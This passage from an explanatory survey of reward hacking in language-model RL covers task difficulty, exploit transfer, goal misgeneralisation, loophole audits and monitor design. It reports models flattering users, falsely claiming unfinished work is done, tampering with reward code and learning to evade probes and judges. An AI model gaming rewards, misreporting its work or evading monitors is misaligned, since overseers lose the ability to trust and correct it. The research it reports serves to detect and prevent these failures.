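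Without any countermeasure, all ten runs on the hard set learned to hack, compared with six of the ten on the easy set. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easy set. With so few runs, a gap this large in the number that hacked would arise by chance about 9% of the time, so the delay is the more reliable result. Among runs that hacked, models trained on the easy set ended up about 4 percentage points better at solving problems honestly. The same pattern held in runs that penalised suspected cheats.

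The arithmetic of GRPO suggests why. If $s$ of the $G$ attempts in a group pass, each passing attempt gets an advantage of

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{G-s}{s}}$$

whether it is honest or not. The table applies this to a group of 16 that contains one cheat.

| Honest passes in the group | Advantage of the cheat | Cheat's share of the push towards passing answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.87 | 100% |
| 3 | 1.73 | 25% |
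| 7 | 1.00 | 13% |
| 14 | 0.26 | 7% |

A problem that the model solves 20% of the time typically gets three honest passes, and one that it solves about half the time gets seven. The honest passes also make honest solutions more likely at the next step, which further reduces the cheat's advantage. On a problem that the model always solves, cheating earns nothing extra. These are averages, though, and even an easy set may contain a few problems on which only the cheat works.

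Easier problems might only delay the hacking, so Wong and colleagues extended all the easy-set runs from 400 steps to 800. The rates of hacking and honest success didn't change much, which suggests that the difference lasts, at least while the problems stay easy. The longer runs don't show what would happen if training later moved to harder problems, as developers usually plan.

They also tried rewarding the model for each test it passed, instead of only for passing all of them. This did not clearly help in the same way, even though it gives an honest but incomplete program some reward. Hacking began slightly later, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the final hacking rates were nearly the same.

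*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026), which used the same programming task, provides more direct evidence that hard problems drive the growth of cheating. Its runs started from models that already cheated in about a quarter of their rollouts. An accurate checker examined a limited number of rollouts, and the training program lowered the reward for any cheats the checker found. When the checker started with the groups that had the fewest passes, cheating fell to nearly zero within about ten steps in all three runs. When it took groups in random order, the cheating rate late in training was still between 36% and 52%, even though the checker examined about twice as many rollouts.

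Difficulty also affects how often a model tries to cheat. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had five models play three puzzle games with access to a set of files. One file contained the solution and another exposed a bug in the game's code. The researchers made Wordle, a word-guessing game, harder by allowing fewer guesses, and the Tower of Hanoi harder by adding disks. For most models and games, cheating became more common as the difficulty rose. They did not train the models on these games, so the result only shows how difficulty affects the number of cheats. But if the same thing happens during RL, hard problems produce more cheats and also give each one more credit.

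However, a model learns less from easy problems. A problem that it solves every time produces no update, and developers run RL largely to improve the model on problems it still gets wrong. Easier data also didn't reliably improve results in Wong and colleagues' other tasks, and in one version of the biography experiment it made hallucination slightly worse.

### From flattery to tampering

In the best-known experiment with a sequence of tasks, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024) trained language models on tasks that offered increasingly serious ways to game the reward. It found that a model could progress from flattering the user to changing the code that calculated its own reward, even though the model had never trained on a task of that kind.

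In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the sequence for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. In the first task, the model answers a philosophical question from a user who has already given an opinion, and is rewarded for agreeing. The original sequence used political opinions. In the second, it rates poor poems by someone applying to graduate school and is rewarded for a generous rating. In the third and fourth, it must say whether everything on a checklist is done. Some items that were the model's job are unfinished, but it scores well by claiming they are done. In the last task, the user asks how many training episodes have taken place. No file contains the answer, but the model can find and edit its reward function, along with a test meant to detect such edits.

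They trained on the first four tasks in order and held out the last for evaluation. At each stage they sampled many attempts, kept those that scored above a threshold, and fine-tuned the model on them before moving to the next task. Two of the three runs ended after the second task, because the model produced fewer than ten successful attempts at the third. The remaining run completed the sequence, but the model never tampered with its reward.

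In a second version, the model could see its score and retry up to five times while generating the training examples. Tampering then appeared in two of three runs, though very rarely. McKee-Reid and colleagues used small budgets and only one model, so their failure to get tampering from standard training is weak evidence against the original finding.

Their records also show that training on earlier tasks can lead a model to try a cheat often on a later one. Before any training, GPT-4o mini never gamed the fourth task in 10,000 attempts. In the one standard run that reached that task, the model produced 342 successful cheats on it within a budget of 100,000 output tokens, after training on only the first three tasks. However, every successful answer in these tasks involved gaming the reward, so the fine-tuning data consisted entirely of such answers. In ordinary training, they would usually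 be a small minority.

### Does the order itself matter?

McKee-Reid and colleagues always used the same order, so their results can't separate the effect of the order from that of the tasks. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested order directly, with much simpler agents. They trained small networks to find an object, such as a red cross, in a maze. They then trained some of these agents again with a different object. Afterwards, they put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. The main comparison covered 108 agents and 276 pairs of objects.

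Agents often retained what they learned in the first stage after training on the second. An agent trained on crosses and then on another object still tended to head for crosses. If the two objects shared a feature, such as being red, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about what was new in the second object.

Brown and Young explain this with a model in which each feature has a value and training adds only the value an object still lacks. In the simplest version, an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises it to 1 by adding equal amounts to each feature. If all values start at zero, training on a red cross gives red and cross 0.5 each. A red diamond then already has a value of 0.5 from red, so the second stage adds only 0.25 to red and 0.25 to diamond. The agent ends up with cross at 0.5 and diamond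 at 0.25. If the red diamond comes first, these two values are reversed, so the agent prefers a different shape even though it trained on the same two objects.

This would suggest putting sound tasks before doubtful ones, so that honest methods already earn most of the available reward when a loophole appears. But overall, the set of tasks an agent had trained on mattered a good deal, while their order accounted for only a small part of the variation in agents' choices. A version of the model that ignored the order of the stages predicted those choices almost as well as the full one, and a version that considered only the last stage did worse. Each agent also had only one training run, and a network that processes maze images may be a poor guide to a language model.

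### Carrying an exploit to a new task

A bad training task does more damage if the cheat a model learns there carries over to other tasks. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, which appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested whether this happens using four tasks with different loopholes, which IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes. In the first, the model graded its own answers with only occasional checks, and it learned to claim that it was always right. In the second, it could raise its score by altering a field in the file it submitted. The third scored summaries by their word overlap with a reference text. In the fourth, the writing style of a prompt indicated whether safe behaviour would earn reward, and the model learned to behave safely only when the prompt was in one of the styles.

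The exploits carried over to other tasks "in structured but limited ways". They could also spread from a model that had learned them to another model fine-tuned on its answers. In several cases, an exploit was harder to remove when the model had learned it through RL rather than by imitation. IBM Research makes the stronger claim that the exploits behave like general skills, but "structured but limited" fits the other evidence better. Khalifa and colleagues found that cheating in a number game carried over to ordinary programming, whereas the models that Yudelson and Ivanov trained on many loopholes still missed easy ones in unfamiliar settings.

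Some exploits carry over between tasks that have little in common. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trained a policy to exploit rewards. Training it to game programming tests raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training it on sycophancy raised its rate of gaming tests from 4.2% to 28.3%. A policy trained to exploit rewards may generalise more readily than one that finds a loophole by accident, so these figures are probably higher than ordinary training would produce.

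An exploit can also persist without any change to the weights. Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with access to the earlier ones. The models often needed several games to find the file with the solution, but after using it once they almost always used it again. The same could happen in a long agent task, where cheating successfully early on would influence the rest of the rollout.

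### When the training tasks fit more than one goal

An agent can learn the wrong goal from a task even if the task's reward has no flaw. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it dodges obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that its designers did not intend. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in every training level, so nothing in training favoured the coin as the goal.

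In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Neither choice is wrong under the training reward, so a designer who cares whether the agent follows color or shape has to include training tasks that separate the two.

A few such tasks may be enough. Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, and the agent became much better at going for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each level, and the agent learned to find coins wherever they were. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze with cheese in the top right corner, it kept heading for the corner even after they varied the cheese's position over a fair-sized area around it.

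Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, looked for a way to find the informative levels automatically. Their method relies on regret, the difference between the reward a policy $\pi$ earns on a level $\theta$ and the most that any policy could earn there:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

A mouse that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it isn't. A training program that favours high-regret levels will therefore keep choosing levels where the cheese is somewhere else until the mouse learns to go for the cheese.

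They proved one result about average reward and another about worst-case regret. Suppose that total reward on a level lies between 0 and 1, and that only 1% of training levels place the cheese away from the corner. Ignoring the cheese lowers the policy's average reward by at most 0.01, so ordinary training that ends within 0.01 of the best average reward may still produce a mouse that seeks the corner. But if the policy's regret is at most 0.01 on its worst training level, its average regret is at most 0.01 on any mixture of training levels, including one made up entirely of levels that were rare in training.

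In practice, the regret-based methods did better than random selection, but not in every case. With levels drawn at random, the mouse needed the cheese to be away from the corner in about 10% of them to learn to go for it. All the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%, and some with less. In a harder game, where the agent collected keys to open chests, one regret-based method did worse than random selection. It estimated the best possible score on a level from the best score the agent had achieved on it. The agent seldom got a high score by luck on the informative levels, so the method underestimated its regret. When the researchers calculated the true best score instead, their most flexible method worked even if only one level in 100,000 was informative.

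Researchers are still working on better estimates of regret, and *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) reports some progress in mazes. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows a problem that better estimates won't fix. Learning can stall when the method keeps choosing levels on which the policy can't reduce its regret any further, even though it could still improve on other levels.

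Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume the reward is correct on the rare levels, which is a more serious problem for language models. Suppose a programming task has faulty tests and a cheating solution passes them once. The best recorded score is now high, so a policy that doesn't cheat and can't solve the task appears to have high regret. The method would then present that task more often, giving the policy more chances to learn the cheat.

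### Finding and repairing loopholes

Removing the loophole avoids many of these difficulties, because a cheat that earns no reward can't spread, however hard the problem is. But finding every loophole is difficult. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) asked three leading models to cheat on 1,860 benchmark tasks in which an agent works at a command line. They succeeded on 409 of them (22%). In Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used set, 47 of 89 tasks had a loophole.

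Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found that the number of exploitable tasks an audit detects depends on the model used. He gave a language model 49 real software bugs and asked for fixes that would pass the tests without solving the problem. He confirmed each exploit by running the code and checking that it behaved differently from the official fix. Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits for 22.4% of the bugs, while the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 57.8% over three runs. One exploit switched off the real fix only when it detected that particular test functions were running. A task that passes an audit may therefore still have a loophole that a later model can find.

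These figures overstate how often ordinary training rewards a wrong answer, because Rajan told the models to cheat and showed them part of the official fix. He also examined 873 solutions from the data behind an existing coding agent, whose developers had kept them because they passed the tests. A language model reviewing the differences judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes. That is well above the 1.2% of cheating examples that set off reward hacking in Khalifa and colleagues' number game. But many of the wrong fixes may be honest mistakes, which could teach a model something different from cheating. Rajan also mentions an experiment on short programming problems in which tests that let wrong answers through changed the model's score on new problems by only 0.20 points, though that score might not reveal a new habit of cheating.

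Repair takes a lot of work and can introduce new faults. According to Rajan, the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, another set of software tasks, repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks in 404 hours of engineering time. At that rate, 10,000 tasks would take about 5,500 hours, or nearly three years for one engineer. A single round of attacks still found exploits in 23 of 100 tasks from the repaired set. Language models can write new tests with less work, but 61.9% of those in Rajan's first experiment also rejected the official fix, so training on them would have penalized correct solutions. A model used as a judge rated seven tasks as now sound, when only one was. Results were much better when Rajan kept only the tests that the official fix passed and the wrong fix failed, which gave him working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes.

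Audits before training also miss flaws that the policy later finds. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a large training run whose developers checked their tasks in advance but still made 305 fixes across 114 collections of tasks during the run. One public collection revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another kept reference solutions on a separate project branch that the model could read.

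Several groups now automate the cycle of attack and repair, as in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026). Rajan reports that the method in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* reduced the success rate of Claude Opus 5's attacks on Terminal-Bench from 69.9% to 12.1%. But an RL run makes so many attempts that it can find much rarer loopholes. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) used RL to search for loopholes in simulated regulations and found that the models kept adapting after each loophole was closed.

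Even perfectly repaired tests would leave the ambiguity that Langosco and colleagues found in CoinRun. If the tests catch every wrong program, a model that tries to pass the tests and one that tries to solve the problem earn the same reward, so training can't distinguish them. The difference would appear only in a later task with weaker tests or none.

Difficulty at least suggests which tasks to repair first, because a loophole matters most where the model rarely succeeds without exploiting it. A developer with limited time can measure the starting model's success rate on each task and repair the hardest ones first, or leave those out until someone has checked them.

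## What happens when bad behaviour is penalised or filtered out?

A developer who cannot fix every loophole can try to detect the rollouts that exploit the rest. Penalising hacks worked well in Khalifa and colleagues' number game, where a program could detect every hack by comparing files. Most loopholes have no such exact test, so developers rely on a monitor, which is a classifier or second model that flags suspect rollouts. Monitors make mistakes, and the policy has many thousands of chances to find those mistakes during RL.

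### How a monitor enters training

Wong and colleagues tested two kinds of monitor on their programming task, in which Qwen3-4B can cheat by replacing the function that runs the tests. The first was a probe, a small classifier that reads Qwen3-4B's internal activity as that model processes an answer. It had been trained on examples of deception unrelated to this task. The second was a judge, a separate language model that reads the answer itself. They used the much larger Qwen3 235B and gave it a general description of reward hacking that did not mention the loophole.

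Either monitor gives each answer a suspicion score. The training program can use that score in three ways:

- A progressive penalty deducts an amount proportional to the score, so even a mildly suspicious answer loses some reward.
- A thresholded penalty deducts a fixed amount when the score is above a cut-off, and nothing otherwise.
- Screening drops rollouts above the cut-off, so they affect neither the group's average nor the direction of the reward update.

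The last two need a cut-off, which determines two rates. Recall is the share of cheats that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest answers that it flags by mistake. Lowering the cut-off raises both. The table shows the rates on programming answers set aside for testing.

| Monitor | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, high cut-off | 13% | 0.8% |
| Probe, standard cut-off | 51% | 9.6% |
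| Probe, low cut-off | 88% | 40% |
| Judge | 67% | 3.5% |

The researchers set the probe's cut-offs to flag 1%, 5% and 10% of honest examples in its validation data. The lowest cut-off flagged four times as many honest programs as intended, so an error rate measured on one kind of data can be a poor guide to the rate on another.

### Ordinary monitors and random ones

In the basic experiment, a flagged answer lost 3.0 points, the same amount a correct program earned. Most runs still learned to hack, whether the monitor was the probe or the judge. Models trained with the judge solved slightly more problems than before training, and models trained with the probe solved slightly fewer. Both did far worse than models trained without the loophole.

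Wong and colleagues then built artificial monitors to test how much accuracy mattered. They knew which answers were cheats, so they randomly flipped some of the true labels to create monitors that were right 90%, 70% or 50% of the time. The 90% and 70% monitors prevented hacking and preserved honest performance at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy.

A policy can learn to exploit a monitor's systematic errors but not its random ones. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of cheats. If its misses are random, every cheat has the same 10% chance of escaping. A cheat that escaped once is no more likely to escape next time, so training can reinforce cheating in general but not any particular style of it. Now suppose the misses all belong to one style of cheat, which makes up 10% of the cheats at the start. Cheats in that style earn full reward every time, while the others earn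 almost nothing. Training makes the successful style more common, and the share of cheats the monitor catches falls towards zero even though the monitor has not changed.

### When cheating still pays

Even random errors leave some profit in cheating. A successful cheat earns 3.5 points, of which 0.5 is for code that compiles, and the penalty reduces this to 0.5. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, the average reward for cheating is

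$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

At the point where hacking usually took off, the model solved about 35% of problems honestly. An honest attempt therefore earned an average reward of 0.5 + 0.35 × 3, or 1.55, before penalties. The monitor wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, which lowers the average by 0.3, to about 1.25. This is still more than hacking earns, so training should favour honest attempts.

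The same arithmetic works for any monitor with random errors. Let $R$ be its recall, $f$ its false positive rate, $p$ the chance of solving the problem honestly, and $w$ the penalty as a multiple of the reward for correctness. Honest work then pays better when

$$w\,(R - f) > 1 - p$$

At a 35% success rate, the right-hand side is 0.65. With a standard penalty, the left-hand side is 0.8 for the 90% monitor, about 0.64 for the real judge and only 0.41 for the probe. Cheating would therefore have remained worthwhile under the probe even if the policy had never learned to evade it. But a random monitor with 70% accuracy has almost the same value as the probe, 0.40, and it did at least as well in training, so low accuracy doesn't fully explain why the real monitors failed.

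Under this rule, cheating is also harder to deter on hard problems. If the model cannot solve a problem, $p$ is zero, and no imperfect monitor with a standard penalty can make honest failure earn as much reward as cheating. Doubling the penalty halves the required gap between recall and the false positive rate, but a larger penalty has drawbacks too.

### How policies evade probes and judges

A policy can get past a probe by changing its answers or by changing its internal activity. To distinguish the two, Wong and colleagues ran the probe on the trained model and the original model as each processed the same answer. If the original model's activity also gets a low score, the probe already missed that kind of answer before training. If only the trained model's score is low, training has changed how the model represents the answer.

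In the runs with a probe penalty, the policy first learned cheats that the probe already missed. Its internal activity changed later, once cheating was common. The change was concentrated around the layer the probe was reading, with little sign of it in much earlier layers. Lowering the reward when the probe fired was enough for the policy to learn to evade it, even without direct information about how the probe worked. Testing only the finished model would not have shown the order of events, and might have suggested that hidden internal changes caused the cheating.

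Judges failed because the policy learned to present cheats so that they looked more innocent. In the first three runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, which were not used in training, fell by between 30% and 34% on the same answers. A second judge that a developer keeps in reserve may therefore miss many of the same cheats.

More capable judges held up better during training, although all four had performed similarly on a fixed set of answers beforehand. Models trained with GLM 5.1, the most capable judge, solved 19.4% of test problems honestly, compared with 12.7% for models trained with Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before scoring helped Qwen3 235B but hurt GLM 5.1.

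Training the probe on the actual loophole also helped. The researchers collected examples of cheating from three runs without a monitor, trained a new probe on them, and repeated those three runs with it. The model did not learn to hack in any of them, and its internal activity did not shift to avoid the probe. The probe also suppressed hacking in seven runs with new random seeds, but in those runs the internal activity shifted about as much as with the original probe. Complete protection seemed to require a probe fitted to the particular run, which means first doing the whole run without protection. Few developers could afford to do that for a large model.

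### How strong should a penalty be?

Wong and colleagues varied the size of the penalty, the cut-off, and the choice between progressive penalties, thresholded penalties and screening. For each combination, they measured the ratio of the average penalty to the rest of the reward during the first 20 steps, before hacking began. When this ratio was higher, fewer runs learned to hack (a correlation of −0.65). Small penalties and monitors with low recall did not stop hacking at all. In those runs, the policy could hack without first evading the monitor, because cheating still increased its reward despite the occasional penalty.

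The more the probe's penalty dominated the reward, the more the policy's internal activity shifted to avoid the probe, though this correlation was weaker (0.24 in magnitude). With a progressive penalty at double strength, 40% of runs collapsed into answers that made no real attempt at the problem. Some were short programs that returned their input, and others were blank space or gibberish. These answers earned nothing for correctness, but the probe did not flag them. Only 12 of the study's 670 runs collapsed, including two where a different reward scheme was the cause, not a monitor.

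The way GRPO calculates advantages helps to explain the collapse. Suppose all 16 attempts at a hard problem are honest failures and the monitor wrongly flags four. The unflagged attempts score 0.5 and the flagged ones −2.5, so their advantages are about +0.58 and −1.73. The group contains no information about how to solve the problem, so the whole update pushes the policy towards whatever the monitor does not flag. Halving the penalty would not help in such a group, because GRPO rescales the scores within each group.

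A progressive penalty makes this more common because two honest failures rarely get exactly the same suspicion score. Nearly every group of failures therefore contains differences in penalty that training can act on.

A monitor can also get worse without any visible hacking. In one run with the low cut-off, the probe flagged about 60% of answers at the start, all of them honest, and almost none by the end. The policy never learned to cheat, but the false positives had taught it to avoid the probe, and its internal activity had shifted. The probe's recall on cheats from other runs fell from 89% to 48%, so if this model later discovered a loophole, the probe would miss about half of its cheats.

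*IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the strength of a penalty automatically. The method compares a model's answers before and after RL and builds a reward function that would explain the change. It breaks this function into separate features and picks out those that contribute unusually high reward in known examples of hacking. One version subtracts their contribution at a fixed weight. Another uses a Lagrange multiplier, as in safe RL for robots, to keep their contribution below a set limit. In tests on problems such as needless length and excessive refusal, the methods reduced hacking and kept other abilities within 3% of the original model's. An adaptive weight removes some of the guesswork in setting a penalty, but it controls only the features identified from known examples.

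### Dropping rollouts instead of penalising them

Screening removes some of the pressure to avoid a monitor. A penalty lowers a flagged answer's advantage, which pushes the policy away from whatever set off the flag, while a screened answer has no advantage and so doesn't push the policy at all. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, screening with a probe completely prevented the shift in internal activity, but hacking still occurred because cheats that the probe missed stayed in the group and received full reward. Screening with judges gave no benefit.

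Even a perfect monitor may not prevent reward hacking. The researchers also screened with the true labels, which removed every reward hack as they defined it, but hacking still broke out in four of ten runs. This happened because their definition counted an answer as a hack only if it replaced the tests and its program was also wrong. Some answers replaced the tests but still solved the problem correctly, so they stayed in training and earned full reward. Since one advantage applies to every token in an answer, the update reinforced replacing the tests along with the correct solution. Answers that successfully replaced the tests but had wrong programs were left out of the update, so it did not discourage them.

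A trainer who screens out bad behaviour therefore needs to remove the whole family of related behaviour, which favours a monitor that flags too much over one that flags too little. Screening also shrinks the usable training data, because a group that loses most of its rollouts may have no differences in reward left to learn from.

### Better monitors in two other tasks

Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to their medical chat and biography tasks. They lowered the cut-offs to raise recall, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, used a more capable judge, and switched the probe from penalties to screening.

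In the medical task, where the model can earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's mistaken guess, the basic probe did not reduce hacking. The improved probe lowered it by 22.4 percentage points compared with no monitor, to the level of models trained without the loophole. Success on ordinary medical questions fell by 1.2 points. The improved judge lowered hacking by 23.2 points and had no effect on success.

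The medical probe illustrates how poorly overall accuracy measures a monitor's usefulness. Lowering the cut-off raised the share of hacks it caught in a test set from 18% to 75%, and the share of other answers it wrongly flagged from 10% to 48%. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62% to 61%. Penalising nearly half of all acceptable answers would probably have done a lot of damage, but screening only discarded them.

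The biography task gave mixed results. Its loophole is a scoring rule that counts detail twice, and the model exploits it by inventing facts. The table gives average scores on unseen subjects, on a scale from 0 to 1. The detail score depends on the number of claims, and the correctness score is the share of claims that a reference text supports.

| Training | Detail | Correctness | Writing quality |
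|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| RL without the loophole | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| RL with the loophole, no monitor | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Basic judge | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Basic probe | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

The improved judge stopped the model from filling biographies with invented facts and lowered the hacking rate by 86.2 percentage points. Both the lower cut-off and the more capable judge were essential. But correctness reached only 0.32, compared with 0.49 for models trained on the repaired scoring rule, so monitoring did not fully make up for the flawed rule.

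The improved probe lowered hacking by only about 9 points. It had caught 68% of hacks in testing, but it caught only about 30% as hacking increased during training. Screening, which had helped elsewhere, made its results slightly worse. If a probe misses most of the invented facts, screening leaves them in the training data with their full reward. The lessons from the programming task carried over in three of the four cases, but all the cases involved one small model and a loophole the researchers already understood.

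### Seeking out rare bad outputs

Monitors can catch misbehaviour only when the policy produces it. A harmful answer that occurs once in a million attempts may never appear during a whole training run, but a service that answers billions of requests would produce thousands of such answers.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, deliberately search for these outputs during training. Their method, RePULSe, trains a second language model to produce answers that the policy could give but that the grader would score badly. The target for this second model is

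$$\sigma(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, e^{-\kappa\, r(y)}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the current policy, $r$ is the reward and $\kappa$ controls how strongly the target favours low reward. This reverses the effect of reward in the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, and it starts from the current policy instead of the reference model. Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of one in a million and scores 3 points below all the others. With $\kappa = 5$, its odds rise by a factor of about 3.3 million, so it makes up roughly 77% of the target. Keeping the policy's own probability in the formula directs the search towards bad answers that the policy might actually give, and away from arbitrary nonsense.

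Each training step then has two parts. The policy writes its own answers and learns from their rewards as usual. The second model also writes answers, which the program weights to match the target more closely, and the update makes those answers less likely:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] \;-\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\sigma}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

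Here $b$ is a baseline such as the average reward, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second part. The second model keeps learning too, because its target changes as the policy improves.

The plain subtraction in the second part matters. Zhao and colleagues first tried ordinary RL on the bad answers, comparing each answer with the group's average. The least bad answers were above that average, so training made them more likely, and the policy soon learned to produce answers that were bad but not the worst.

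The first experiment was small enough that the probability of a bad output could be calculated exactly. A small model completed the phrase "This man is a" with two tokens, and a toxicity classifier supplied the reward. Ordinary RL quickly made swear words less likely, but their probability then fell little further. RePULSe kept reducing it and reached a much lower final level, with almost the same average reward.

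The researchers then trained chat models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, some of them designed to provoke harmful answers. An answer counted as bad if its reward fell below a very low threshold. At both sizes, RePULSe achieved a better trade-off between average performance and the rate of bad answers than standard RL or RL with extra penalties for low scores. It also seemed to make the models harder to attack. The researchers used an automatic search to find a disruptive string of tokens to add to each of ten harmful requests, then sampled 1,000 answers per request. Fewer of these attacks produced a bad answer from the RePULSe models, though ten requests are too few to estimate the size of the benefit well.

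RePULSe takes about twice as much computing time per step as ordinary RL, because two models must generate answers. The main comparisons allowed for this by giving RePULSe half as many policy updates, which was fair for models that had almost finished improving. With weaker KL penalties, where the policy was still improving, RePULSe fell far behind ordinary RL with twice as many updates. Setting $\alpha$ too high also lowered average performance. With a KL penalty, some loss of average performance is unavoidable near the end of training, because the policy with the best average score still gives bad answers a small probability.

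The second model is also a hazard because it is trained to produce harmful output. The risk is small with a 1-billion-parameter model, but a developer using a highly capable one would have to keep it from leaking. The method might also work less well on a model that already behaves well, because the second model would have few bad answers to learn from.

RePULSe searches for answers that the grader scores badly, but a successful reward hack scores well. In the programming task, the search would therefore steer away from answers that replaced the tests, unless a monitor had already lowered their reward. RePULSe can make recognised failures rarer, but it cannot reveal errors in the grader.

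### Exploring unsafe reasoning

A trainer can also let a single model explore harmful ideas, as long as its final answer is safe. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, use this approach to reduce over-refusal, where safety training makes a model reject harmless requests that only sound dangerous. They argue that many models either avoid every unsafe interpretation and refuse, or follow an unsafe line of thought into an unsafe answer. A model that can think through an unsafe interpretation and then recover should be better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

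The SEAR method trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing before it answers. On harmful prompts, an automatic moderation system scores the reasoning and the answer separately. The model gets more reward for more harmful reasoning, up to a cap, and more reward for safer answers. On harmless prompts, it gets reward for being helpful.

Adding the two rewards together and applying the total to the whole response did not work well. The answers soon became about as safe as they could be, so only more harmful reasoning could raise the total further. Harmful reasoning then spread to harmless prompts, and the answers there became less helpful. When Kim and Kumar left out responses whose answers were already fully safe, the reasoning became less harmful instead. They solved this by calculating two advantages for each response, one for the reasoning tokens and one for the answer tokens.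 Reasoning on harmful prompts then became more harmful without growing out of control, and the answers stayed safe.

The table compares the three approaches. The overall score combines resistance to attacks with willingness to answer harmless requests that sound alarming. The last two columns show how safe the model's answers were on two sets of harmful prompts when the researchers replaced the start of its reasoning with harmful text.

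| Reward | Overall score | Safety on ClearHarm | Safety on Fortress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answer only | 0.892 | 0.869 | 0.769 |
| Both rewards over the whole response | 0.910 | 0.894 | 0.798 |
| Separate rewards (SEAR) | 0.930 | 0.901 | 0.815 |

Qwen3-32B, an open model about 20 times larger, scored 0.752 and 0.659 on the last two tests. SEAR also kept its general abilities better than the two alternatives. But SEAR's lead over the version with combined rewards is small, particularly on ClearHarm. Results varied between and within runs, so the researchers averaged the weights of four trained models for each method. The table therefore does not show how reliably a single run would produce the same benefit.

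The most obvious drawback is that the reasoning itself contains harmful text. In one example, the model works through a blackmail plan in its reasoning before refusing to help, so anyone who can read the reasoning still gets some of that help. Such reasoning would also make it harder to monitor a model's written thoughts for harmful intentions, because these would appear even when the model went on to behave well.

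Rewarding harmful reasoning might also encourage bad behaviour elsewhere, as narrow training on bad advice did in GPT-4o. Kim and Kumar tested the model's mathematics, science and reading comprehension, but these tests would not reveal broad misalignment. The method also depends on a clear boundary between thinking and answering. Training teaches the model to keep its final answer safe, but an agent that runs commands between stretches of reasoning could do harm before it reaches that answer.

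## Does it help to reward the method and not only the result?

SEAR scores a model's reasoning separately from its answer, but most RL on language models scores only the final result. Researchers call this an outcome reward. A process reward scores each step on the way. In the notation of *Graph Reasoning Paradigm* (2026), the two are

$$R_{\text{outcome}} = r(s_T), \qquad R_{\text{process}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)$$

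where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action the model takes there, and $T$ is the last step. On a mathematics problem, an outcome reward checks the final number and a process reward checks every line. A wrong answer can then still earn credit for the good lines before the mistake. Process rewards can also catch bad reasoning that happens to end well, which seems to be common. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that correct answers to school mathematics problems often came with invalid written reasoning, especially on harder problems.

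Process rewards may also improve safety. Suppose an agent that keeps a company's accounts moves losses between subsidiaries over many steps to make the company look healthy in the final report. An outcome reward would reinforce every transfer. But if an overseer scores each transfer by whether they can see how it helps the company, the transfers get no reward, even if nobody works out what they were for.

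### When step scores go wrong

Step scores usually come from a process reward model, a network that assesses whether each step is correct or useful. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if this network rewards steps that only look plausible, the policy may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

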